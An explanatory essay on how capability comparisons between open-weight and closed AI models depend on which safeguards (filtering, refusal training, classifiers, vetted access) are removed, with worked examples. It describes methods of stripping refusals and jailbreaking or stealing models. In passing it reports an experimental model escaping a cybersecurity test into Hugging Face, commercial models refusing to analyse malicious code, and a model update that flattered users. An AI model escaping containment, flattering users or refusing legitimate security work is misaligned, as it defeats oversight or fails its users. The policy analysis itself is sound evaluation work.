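# Should capability comparisons between open and closed AI models be run with safeguards removed?

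## Open models, closed models and the safeguards around them

A trained large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what it produces from a given input. Developers of open models publish these weights, while developers of closed models keep them private and sell access. Governments, companies and researchers compare open and closed models to measure the gap in their capabilities, especially in subjects such as hacking and biology, where a capable model could help someone do damage. The result depends partly on the safeguards that developers build into and around their models, because a model that refuses a task scores no better than one that cannot do it. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether to remove these safeguards before they compare models.

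Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Examples include Z.AI's GLM series, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and lets others use the model through an interface it controls, such as a chat website or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests). Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. People often call open-weight models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two terms because most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline.

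People who download a model can run it privately, adapt it and rely on it not to change, but the developer cannot take it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

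### The protections, in the order developers add them

Developers use several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Model-level safeguards are trained into the model's weights, while system-level safeguards are part of the service through which people access the model.

| Safeguard | What it does | Where it sits | After a download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Keeps chosen knowledge out of the model | In the weights, as a gap | Remains until someone trains the model on the missing material |
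| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline certain requests | In the weights | Comes with the model, but the new owner can undo it |
| Classifiers | Block requests or answers | In the service | Gone, unless the new operator runs one |
| Monitoring and account bans | Find abusive users and cut them off | In the service | Gone |
| Vetted access | Relaxes other safeguards for approved users | In the service | Gone: everyone has the same file |

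Developers can filter training data by removing documents on a dangerous subject before pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a filter of this kind for knowledge related to biological weapons. It kept every document that contained fewer than two terms from a technical list, which covered about 92% of the pretraining text, and a small text classifier could then judge the rest. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

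The team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on filtered text, then tried to restore the knowledge that had been filtered out by fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples). The models were still resistant to this after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

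The reason for the difference matters for everything that follows. Later training mostly changes what a model is disposed to do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)

A survey of research into models' internal workings describes safety training as often a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain in the model. Filtering the training data leaves no such hidden capabilities to uncover. Anyone who wants the missing knowledge has to teach it to the model, and suitable text may be harder to get than computing time. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good material for this retraining could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert help. An evaluator can switch off a classifier during a test but can't restore filtered knowledge that way, so a low score in a filtered subject reflects the model's capability.

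The gap left by filtering is not permanent, though. The filtered models did well on biology questions when the prompt included the relevant paper's abstract, so a filtered model may score much higher with a search tool than without one. Retraining can also fill the gap. In models that work on proteins instead of text, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports almost complete recovery after fine-tuning on the removed data, with larger models needing more compute.

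It is hard to tell how much filtering matters in today's leading models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that it works better as models grow. Their largest filtered model learned medicine as if it had been trained with 7,000 times less compute. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, achieved further resistance by suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. But both experiments used models with under two billion parameters, and medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. Casper and colleagues cite a test on a real release, gpt-oss, in which filtering proved ineffective. They also leave open whether filtering can work for hacking at all, because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

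Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Developers do it after pretraining, as part of teaching the model how to behave. *Second Key Update*, an instalment of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), describes the common method. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answers they rated well. Developers also write attacks meant to draw out harmful answers and train the model to refuse those too. The resulting behaviour is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it, but an owner who can retrain the model can often undo it easily.

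Since refusal training acts on a model's willingness, a developer can also make a version without it. A helpful-only model is made without refusal training, or with it undone, and is used in internal tests to see what the model can do when it does not decline. OpenAI has released a related but different kind of model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved security professionals. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive on security tasks and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every test. A developer can change how permissive a model is while leaving its skill roughly the same.

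A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the model it guards, that screens what users send and what the model returns. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design from Anthropic. The first stage uses very little compute and checks all traffic. It passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage instead of blocking them, so it can tolerate many false alarms. The second stage judges the answer together with the request that led to it. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Hired attackers spent over 1,700 hours on it without finding a single technique that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

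That 0.05% is an average over all requests. Capability tests are very different from average traffic, so a tester could be blocked on nearly every question even if most customers never are. For Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and aims to block the first two. The second, "high-risk dual use", covers penetration testing and exploit development, which are typical tasks in hacking benchmarks. A deliberate safety margin also blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic went further in biology, where it launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked and diverted to a less capable model.

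Classifiers run as part of the service that hosts a model. A developer may publish one alongside an open-weight model, which still helps honest operators, but Tse and colleagues observe that anyone with the weights can trivially disable it. The developer of a closed model can also change what its classifiers block at any time. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic kept most of the earlier blocks but began to allow some vulnerability discovery. Two tests of a closed service may therefore differ because the rules changed between them.

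**Monitoring, bans and vetted access.** Developers of closed models also look for patterns of misuse across many conversations and can close the accounts behind them. In a September 2026 case described in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic cut off users who had reportedly concealed their location and the purpose of their work. Developers can't do any of this once a model runs on somebody else's computer.

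Vetted access loosens safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI's scheme for security work is called Daybreak. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for the general public and for users in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. Organisations in the higher tier, Daybreak Red, can turn on a setting that reduces refusals, though some safeguards stay in place. Anthropic has had three tiers for verified security professionals since October 2026. Identifying what someone tested therefore requires both the closed model's name and its configuration, meaning the exact set of safeguards and model changes in effect during the test.

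### What a capability comparison is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. The tester gives each model the same tasks, allows a certain number of attempts at each, and reports a success rate. If a model solves a task in three attempts out of five, the tester usually gives it either 60% credit for that task or full credit because at least one attempt worked. Occasional refusals lower the score less under the second method, since one attempt without a refusal may be enough.

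In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks. Eighteen of the tasks were within reach of a technically minded non-expert, and eight required a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, 350 in all, and could use up to 2.5 million tokens on each attempt. To measure endurance, a second test had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and scored them on the number of steps completed. AISI concluded that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier.

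Several groups use figures like that one. Defenders can use the interval to repair their systems with the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Regulators and other officials want to know how quickly the interval is shrinking. AISI had measured it at six to ten months through most of 2025. Buyers care about price as well as capability. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2.

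Developers of open-weight models need to compare a new model with what is already available before releasing it, to judge how much danger it would add. In their framework, Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for a model more capable than the best closed models, and lighter measures for one well below them. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights last.

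### Blocked tasks and failed tasks

Suppose two models each solve 42 of 70 tasks. The first tried all 70 and failed 28, while the second could have solved all 70 but was stopped by safeguards on 28. Both score 60%, so the score alone doesn't show which is more capable. This would matter less if safeguards held back open and closed models equally, but an open-weight model on a tester's own machine has at most its refusal training, while a closed model may also have classifiers and access rules. A block can also be hard to notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two configurations with the same weights: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a few vetted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers detect hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 therefore scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on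 such tasks, and Mythos 5 scores far ahead of both on tests such as exploit development. A tester who compared an open-weight model with Fable 5 would find a much weaker closed model than one who compared it with Mythos 5.

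## Deciding what the comparison measures

Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 score so differently, there is no single answer to how capable the underlying model is. An evaluator has to decide which answer to look for before running any tests. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a measurement should estimate its estimand. When evaluators compare two models, the estimand is the difference between two scores, and each score depends on four inputs:

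*S*(model, configuration, effort, tasks)

*S* is the percentage of tasks solved. The model is the set of weights as the developer trained them, including any gaps left by filtering the training data. The configuration covers the active safeguards and any later changes to the weights. Effort covers the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget. Further training counts as configuration rather than effort because it changes the weights. The tasks include their marking rules.

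*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) uses a similar notation with seven inputs: the model, the benchmark, its version, the prompting method, the computing budget, the judge and the date. The shorter form groups most of these and adds the configuration, because none of the seven is specifically for safeguards. The date still matters for a closed model because its classifiers may change.

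Changing any one of the inputs can change which model comes out ahead. The configuration, for example, changed Fable 5's rank on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two scores for the model. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when the older Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards stopped. When Vals AI counted those questions as failures, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and came 94th.

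The result of a comparison also depends on how answers are marked and how many attempts each model gets. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examines public rankings of AI agents, which are models that work through a task in steps using tools. On one benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first when human experts marked the results, but GPT-4o came first when a small AI model marked them. On another, scores rose by 17.7 to 20.4 points when one success in four attempts was enough for full credit.

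The evaluator also has to decide how far beyond the chosen tasks the result should apply. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on that population, because a different sample of questions might have favored the lower-scoring one.

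Huang concludes that a ranking under one estimand should not be treated as a ranking under another. The question of which model is more capable therefore has no answer until the evaluator has fixed all four inputs for both models.

### Six configurations

A closed model has three main configurations. The **public service** is what an ordinary customer gets, with every safeguard on. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 automatically handles the requests that Fable 5's classifiers stop, but API customers have to turn this feature on. When it is on, a tester is measuring two models. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Fable 5 at 64.9 on its index of ten tests, with some requests going to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of the tasks.

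Testing with **system-level safeguards off** means that the developer disables the classifiers for the tester but leaves the refusal training in the weights. A **helpful-only** version also lacks effective refusal training, and people outside the developer can rarely use one.

An open-weight model also has three configurations. **As released**, it runs on the tester's own machines with its refusal training intact and nothing added. A company that hosts the model may add safeguards, so a test through its API could measure a different configuration. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the weights and ran them itself. It warned that tests through hosted services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

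A model with **refusals removed** has the same knowledge and skills but no longer declines requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made such a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that extra training could bring its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% without lowering its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA. Users don't need to do this themselves, because other people have published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models.

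A model **trained further for the domain** has also had extra training in the subject of the test. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on biology problems with a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges. They had in mind someone with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

### Equal treatment and equal access

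Evaluators who want a fair comparison can still choose different configurations, because fairness can mean equal treatment or equal access. Equal treatment means removing the same safeguards, such as refusal training, from both models. Equal access means picking an actor and testing the best version of each model that this actor could get. If the actor is planning an attack, the evaluator leaves the closed model's safeguards on and modifies the open model as far as the attacker could.

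Equal treatment has the advantage of isolating what the weights can do, so the result doesn't change when a developer adjusts a classifier. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score without classifiers describes a version of Fable 5 that the public can't reach. This is a good reason not to present such a score as describing the product, but the score can still accurately measure what the weights can do.

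In practice, equal treatment depends on the closed model's developer. Independent testers could not evaluate Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it publicly. The phrase "the same safeguards" can also be misleading, because turning classifiers off for every model changes only the closed one.

The case for equal access starts with the harm a model could help cause. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that tests of dangerous capabilities should measure how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome, compared with the tools that actor already has. The same model may help a novice a great deal but add very little for a state with its own laboratories. Such a test should include the closed model's classifiers, because they limit the help the actor gets.

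Equal access produces a different answer for each actor, and it requires an estimate of how well that actor can get around the closed model's safeguards. People can sometimes do this by jailbreaking, which means wording requests so that a model answers what it would normally refuse, or by splitting a harmful request into parts that look harmless. In biology, Wallace and colleagues accounted for these workarounds by testing a helpful-only version of OpenAI's closed model o3, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from it. This is cautious, but it assumes the safeguards stop nothing.

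Medical and social researchers face a similar choice in randomised trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the effect of offering people an AI system from its effect on those who use it. The effect of the offer is measured across everyone who received it, including people who never took it up. Similarly, a score on the public service includes tasks that the safeguards blocked. Both quantities are legitimate, but it is a mistake to report one as the other.

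A comparison can be fair even if the models are tested with different settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends marking all models' answers in the same way but is more flexible about how testers obtain them. If the aim is to find out what a model can do, a prompt that works badly with that model is of little use, even if every other model received the same one.

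### An example with 100 tasks

An invented example shows how much the choice of configurations can affect scores. Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally hard tasks and both models get the same effort. Without any safeguards, the closed model solves 60. On the public service, classifiers block 30 tasks, and the model solves 60% of the other 70, or 42. With the classifiers off, its refusal training still leads it to decline five tasks, and it solves 60% of the other 95, or 57.

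The open-weight model solves 40 tasks as released, 42 with its refusals removed, and 50 after further training in the subject. Pairing each of the three closed configurations with each of the three open ones gives nine gaps. The table shows the closed model's lead in percentage points.

| Closed model | Open model as released: 40 | Open model with refusals removed: 42 | Open model trained further: 50 |
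|---|---|---|---|
| Public service: 42 | +2 | 0 | −8 |
| System-level safeguards off: 57 | +17 | +15 | +7 |
| Helpful-only: 60 | +20 | +18 | +10 |

Comparing the helpful-only closed model with the open model whose refusals are gone gives a lead of 18 points. This pairing favours neither side on safeguards, which makes it a useful reference point for the other pairings.

The public service leads the open model as released by only 2 points. This comparison favours the open model because safeguards reduced the number of tasks solved by 18 for the closed model and by only two for the open model. The 2-point gap is the right figure for an ordinary customer choosing between them, but someone who saw only this result might think the two models were almost equally capable.

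With system-level safeguards off, the closed model leads the open model as released by 17 points. CAISI used this pairing to measure GLM-5.2's capabilities. The evaluator changes only the closed model, which leaves both models with refusal training as their only safeguard. In the example, the two models lose about the same number of tasks to refusals, so the comparison comes close to treating them equally. If the open model lost 20 tasks to refusals instead of two, it would score 22 and the closed model's lead would grow to 35 points. The pairing would then strongly favour the closed model, even though anyone with the open model's weights could recover those 20 tasks.

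The helpful-only closed model leads the further-trained open model by 10 points. This comparison favours the open model, because only that model received extra training in the test's subject. A developer might accept the imbalance out of caution before releasing an open-weight model, since the comparison is more likely to overstate than understate that model's relative ability.

Wallace and colleagues made this kind of comparison in biology, between further-trained gpt-oss and helpful-only o3. They did not give the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 the same training, and they acknowledged that this underestimated those models' worst-case capabilities. Their comparison with these models therefore also favoured gpt-oss.

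When the public service is compared with the further-trained open model, the order reverses and the closed model trails by 8 points. Of the nine pairings, this one favours the open model most. It represents equal access for a skilled, well-funded attacker who can train the open model but can't get past the closed model's safeguards at all.

To relax that last assumption, let *f* be the share of the 18 lost tasks that the attacker recovers by jailbreaking the closed model. The closed model then solves 42 + 18*f* tasks, and its lead over the further-trained open model is 18*f* − 8. The two models tie when the attacker recovers eight of the lost tasks (*f* = 8/18, or about 44%). If the attacker recovers fewer, the open model solves more tasks.

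What counts as equal access also depends on the user. A novice who can't train a model but can download an uncensored one can choose between two models that each score 42, so the closed model has no lead. A security team might have both the developer's permission to use the closed model without classifiers and the skill to train the open one, in which case the closed model leads by 7 points.

The example treats every score as exact. In a real test with 100 tasks, each of these scores would have a standard error of about 5 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores would be about 7 points if their errors were independent, though testing both models on the same tasks usually reduces it. A 2-point lead would be indistinguishable from zero, and even the 8-point deficit would be doubtful. Huang found the same problem on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, where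 39 of the 45 possible pairs among the top ten entries were too close to rank.

### Separating capability from the effect of safeguards

The difference between the gap people see in public and the gap without safeguards can be worked out exactly. Let *C* be the closed model's helpful-only score and *O* the open model's score with refusals removed. Let *a* be the points that safeguards cost the closed model, and *b* the points that refusals cost the open model. The public service then scores *C* − *a*, and the open model as released scores *O* − *b*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

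deployed gap = (*C* − *a*) − (*O* − *b*) = (*C* − *O*) − *a* + *b*

The deployed gap equals the safeguards-off gap, minus the amount safeguards lower the closed model's score, plus the amount they lower the open model's score. In the example, 2 = 18 − 18 + 2. The two 18s match only by coincidence, because the public service and the open model without refusals both solve 42 tasks.

Two models without safeguards that scored 42 and 40 would also be 2 points apart. To tell that case apart from the example, an evaluator needs to know *a* and *b*, or at least a plausible range for each.

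Finding *a* requires knowing how many of the blocked tasks the closed model would otherwise have solved. The classifiers in the example block 30 tasks, but the model would have failed 12 of those anyway, so blocking lowers its score by 18 points. This calculation works because all the tasks in the example are equally hard. In a real benchmark, the blocked tasks may be harder or easier than the rest, and an evaluator can often only put bounds on the loss.

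It is also hard to divide the drop in score between safeguards, because each one's share depends on the order in which the evaluator removes them. If the evaluator turns off the classifiers first and then removes the refusal training, the score rises from 42 to 57 and then to 60, so the classifiers seem to account for 15 points and the refusal training for 3. If the evaluator removes the refusal training first, the score stays at 42, because the five tasks the model would have declined are among the 30 that the classifiers block. Turning off the classifiers then raises the score to 60, so they seem to account for all 18 points.

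A replacement model also changes *a*. Suppose an older model answers the 30 blocked tasks and solves 12 of them. The public service then solves 54 tasks instead of 42, and its lead over the open model as released grows from 2 points to 14, even though neither of the two models being compared has improved.

In real tests, the effect of safeguards on a closed model's score varies widely with the tasks. For *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Vals AI ran the model with two older Claude models as replacements, then recalculated the scores, counting every task the replacements had helped on as a failure. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, they had helped on 23 of 267 tasks, and the score fell from 85.02% to 79.03%. On SRE Bench, they had helped on 195 of 262, and it fell from 22.90% to 10.69%. The score on a legal research benchmark changed by less than one point. These differences are not the same as *a*, which can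 only be measured by testing Fable 5.1 without safeguards, but they show that an effect measured on one benchmark can't be assumed to hold on another.

The amount by which safeguards lower an open-weight model's score varies just as much. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and trained it further, it beat their approximate human-expert baseline of 20%. On their hacking tests, gpt-oss never refused, so *b* was zero.

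Other open-weight models have behaved similarly on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks on which CAISI tested its safeguards. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting such work either. In hacking, the difference between the deployed gap and the safeguards-off gap therefore seems to come mostly from the closed models' safeguards. In biology, safeguards on both open and closed models can contribute, and an open model that refuses many requests could even make the closed model's lead look larger than it is.

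The amount of performance a closed model loses to its safeguards can also change over time. When Anthropic re-released Fable 5 after its June 2026 debut, it added a cybersecurity classifier that also flagged more harmless coding requests. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on the company's software engineering benchmark fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Most of the loss was in debugging, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on Mercor's benchmark of professional office work barely changed. An evaluator comparing open-weight models with the public Fable 5 on the software benchmark would have seen the gap narrow by about 10 points even if no open-weight model had improved.

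The nine possible gaps fall between −8 and +20, so an evaluator who chooses among them after seeing the scores could report that either model is ahead. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends defining the estimand before collecting data, because researchers who can switch estimands afterwards are more likely to report false positives. The International Network advises evaluators to specify the purpose first, record whether safeguards were on or off, and explain why that choice suits the purpose.

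For the example, an adequate definition might be "the difference between the helpful-only closed model and the open model with refusals removed in the percentage of these 100 tasks solved, with one attempt per task and the same tools and computing budget". That difference is 18 points. Anyone who wants to express it in months would have to specify the same conditions for the older closed models too.

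## Which decisions need the worst case and which the deployed case

What to measure depends on the decision the comparison will inform. Some decisions need a worst-case measurement, which estimates the most a particular kind of actor could get from a model after removing every safeguard they can. Others need a deployed-case measurement, which estimates what the model does in the form people actually use. Several need the worst case for one model and the deployed case for the other.

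The table lists five common decisions, and its last column applies them to the invented 100-task benchmark. The closed model solves 60 tasks without safeguards and 42 on its public service. The open-weight model solves 40 as released, 42 with refusals removed and 50 after further training. As before, *f* is the share of the 18 tasks lost to safeguards that an attacker recovers by jailbreaking the closed model.

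| Decision | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed model's lead in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to release weights | Public service, plus whatever attackers can get past its safeguards | Trained further for the domain | −8 to +10, depending on *f* |
| How long defenders have | Helpful-only | Refusals removed, or trained further | +18 or +10 |
| Which country or company leads | Helpful-only | Refusals removed | +18 |
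| What misuse today's products allow | Public service, under attack | Modified versions already in circulation | 0 to +18, depending on *f* |
| Which model to buy | The service the buyer qualifies for | The version the buyer will run | +2 as released, −8 if the buyer trains it |

### Matching the configuration to the decision

A developer deciding whether to publish weights should test the most dangerous version that someone could make from them, because that version may exist soon after the release. The developer also needs to know what attackers can already do with other models, including closed models whose safeguards they can bypass. If a closed model were the only alternative, the release would give attackers something new only where the open model is more capable than what they can already get from the closed one.

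When defenders use the gap to estimate their preparation time, as AISI does, the closed model must be tested without its safeguards, because defenders are preparing for what the weights can do. In the example, the open model without refusals completes 42 tasks, 18 fewer than the closed model without safeguards. The public service also completes 42, so testing it instead would make it seem that defenders had no time left. Leaving refusal training in the open model would make the preparation time look longer than it is.

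Attackers can also get the capability before any open-weight model catches up, if someone steals the closed model's weights or finds a reliable way around its classifiers. The lag between closed and open models is therefore closer to an upper limit on the time defenders have than to a forecast of it.

When officials ask which country or company leads, they usually want to know who can build the more capable model. Blocking hacking requests doesn't mean a company is behind in engineering, and its own staff may use the model without the blocks. For this question, it makes sense to remove safeguards from both models and compare the helpful-only version of the closed model with the open model without refusals.

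Some tests, though, are meant to measure refusals. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article calling for public tests of Chinese models, describes a CAISI test in which one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all. Refusing counts in a model's favour in that test but against it on a hacking benchmark, so a single ranking that combined the two would be hard to interpret.

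To find out what misuse today's products allow, evaluators need to test the closed model as the public gets it and try to get past its safeguards as real attackers would. The deployed case is less obvious for an open-weight model, because people also use versions other than the one its developer released. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They also note that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A deployed-case measurement has to include versions like these, so the worst case is much closer to the deployed case for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

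A buyer needs test results for the version it will run. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. High scores for the American models with safeguards removed would not have helped Hugging Face with this work.

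The buyer often has to do this testing itself. Just Security reports that Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight models, and that it leaves risk evaluation to the customer. A buyer should also check more than capability. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. An ordinary programming benchmark would probably not detect this effect.

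### The case for measuring the worst case

A developer that wrongly holds a model back can release it later, but it can't recall published weights. This is a reason to test for the high end of what attackers might achieve instead of the average. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) go further in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, and propose that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warn against taking this as evidence of safety. Without advance testing, people might discover only after a model's release that it had crossed a dangerous threshold.

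The best reply is that withholding a model has drawbacks too. Companies lose a model they could run privately and adapt, and researchers lose one they could study. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. The fact that a release can't be undone also doesn't settle how capable an attacker the evaluator should assume. That fact is a strong argument when a model might cross a dangerous threshold, but a weak one when people can already download much more capable models.

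A test of the released version also misses later changes to the model. Wallace and colleagues criticise recent open-weight releases for estimating harm from how often the model refuses unsafe prompts, because a determined attacker can train the refusals away. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose, and standard tests often failed to detect this.

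Refusal rates are still informative for open-weight models. Many people use these models through a hosting company and never touch the weights, and refusals may stop a casual user who wouldn't look for another version. But once somebody has published an uncensored copy, downloading it takes no more skill than downloading the original. Refusal rates are most informative for models that are too large for most people to run, because those people depend on a host, which may add its own safeguards.

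Worst-case testing makes sense for closed models too, because their safeguards can fail. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary rulebook for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, lists theft of the model and removal of its guardrails among the sources of risk that developers should consider. Its glossary describes one class of outside attacker as about ten experienced security professionals who have several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target at the start.

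Theft of a model's weights is worse than a jailbreak. A jailbreak recovers some of the blocked answers until the developer notices and fixes it. A thief keeps the weights permanently and can remove the refusals or train the model further, as anyone could if the developer had published them. In the example, the thief would start with a model that completes 60 tasks rather than 42.

Still, a helpful-only score measures a closed model as though someone had already defeated its safeguards, which may never happen. Some safeguards are hard to beat, as Anthropic's hired attackers found with its newer classifiers. To estimate the risk from a closed model, an evaluator needs to measure both what the weights can do, which indicates how bad a failure would be, and how well the safeguards hold, which indicates how likely a failure is.

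### The case for measuring the deployed case

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* makes the most direct argument for leaving safeguards on, which is that the public can't use Fable 5 without them. A score for the version without safeguards can also mislead buyers, who may pay for a capability that the service then blocks.

The deployed case is the right test for customers but a less informative one for danger. A deployed-case result can become outdated as soon as the developer loosens a classifier, approves more users for the less restricted version or has the weights stolen, while a safeguards-off score for the same weights remains valid.

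Critics can also object that the attacker in a worst-case test is unrealistic. Wallace and colleagues gave their well-funded attacker OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, and noted that assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. Few people have that much skill and money, and fewer still also want to cause mass harm. An evaluator who presents the result as what an ordinary criminal could do will exaggerate the danger.

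But only one person needs the skill to remove a model's refusals or train it further in a dangerous subject, because that person can then publish the new weights for everyone else. The evaluator should therefore ask which steps each attacker has to repeat, such as obtaining biological materials, learning to work with them and avoiding arrest. A realistic test for a novice might pair a model modified by experts with a user who has no expertise.

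This reply holds only if someone publishes the modified model, and the well-funded groups most able to make one may prefer to keep it secret. So a further-trained version is less certain to reach novices than a version with its refusals removed, which people already publish routinely. An evaluator can account for this by testing both versions and stating which actor each one represents.

Finally, safeguards are part of the product. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including the permissions an AI agent receives and the isolated environments it runs in. By that standard, testing a closed model without its classifiers may give an accurate result, but not for the product people use.

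The same point can support the worst case, though. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the software that turns a chatbot into an agent able to run code and use files. An attacker with an open-weight model chooses that software too. An evaluator who considers the whole system therefore has to count the tools the attacker would add as well as the safeguards the developer has added. Users control most of this system when the model is open-weight, as developers do when it is closed.

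Most arguments for testing the worst case concern people who can modify the model, while most arguments for testing the deployed case concern people who can't, so the two cases conflict less than they seem to. The main disagreement is about how many people can modify the model and how soon their modified versions reach everyone else.

### What a release adds to what already exists

According to the marginal-risk argument, a developer should judge a release by the harm it adds to what existing technology allows. If anyone can already download three models that help with a dangerous task, publishing a fourth may make little difference. Wallace and colleagues call this added harm "differential harm". They gave it more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model after publishing it.

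The comparison needs a baseline. Let *N* be the score that a given attacker could reach with the new model, and *B* the best score that the same attacker could reach with anything already available. Then:

added capability = *N* − *B*, or zero if *B* is larger

In the example, the new open model solves 50 tasks after further training. Suppose an older open-weight model solves 38 as released and 46 after the same training, and the closed model solves 42 for attackers because they can't get past its safeguards. The attackers' best alternative is then the older model, so releasing the new one adds 50 − 46 = 4 tasks.

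An evaluator could easily get a different answer by choosing the wrong configuration for the baseline. If it trained only the new model and tested the older open model as released, the best alternative would be the closed model's 42, and the release would appear to add 8 tasks. If it used the helpful-only closed model, which solves 60, the release would appear to add nothing. The correct figure also depends on how many of the tasks blocked by the closed model's safeguards attackers can recover through jailbreaks. Above 22%, the closed model replaces the older open model as the best alternative, and at 44% the release adds nothing.

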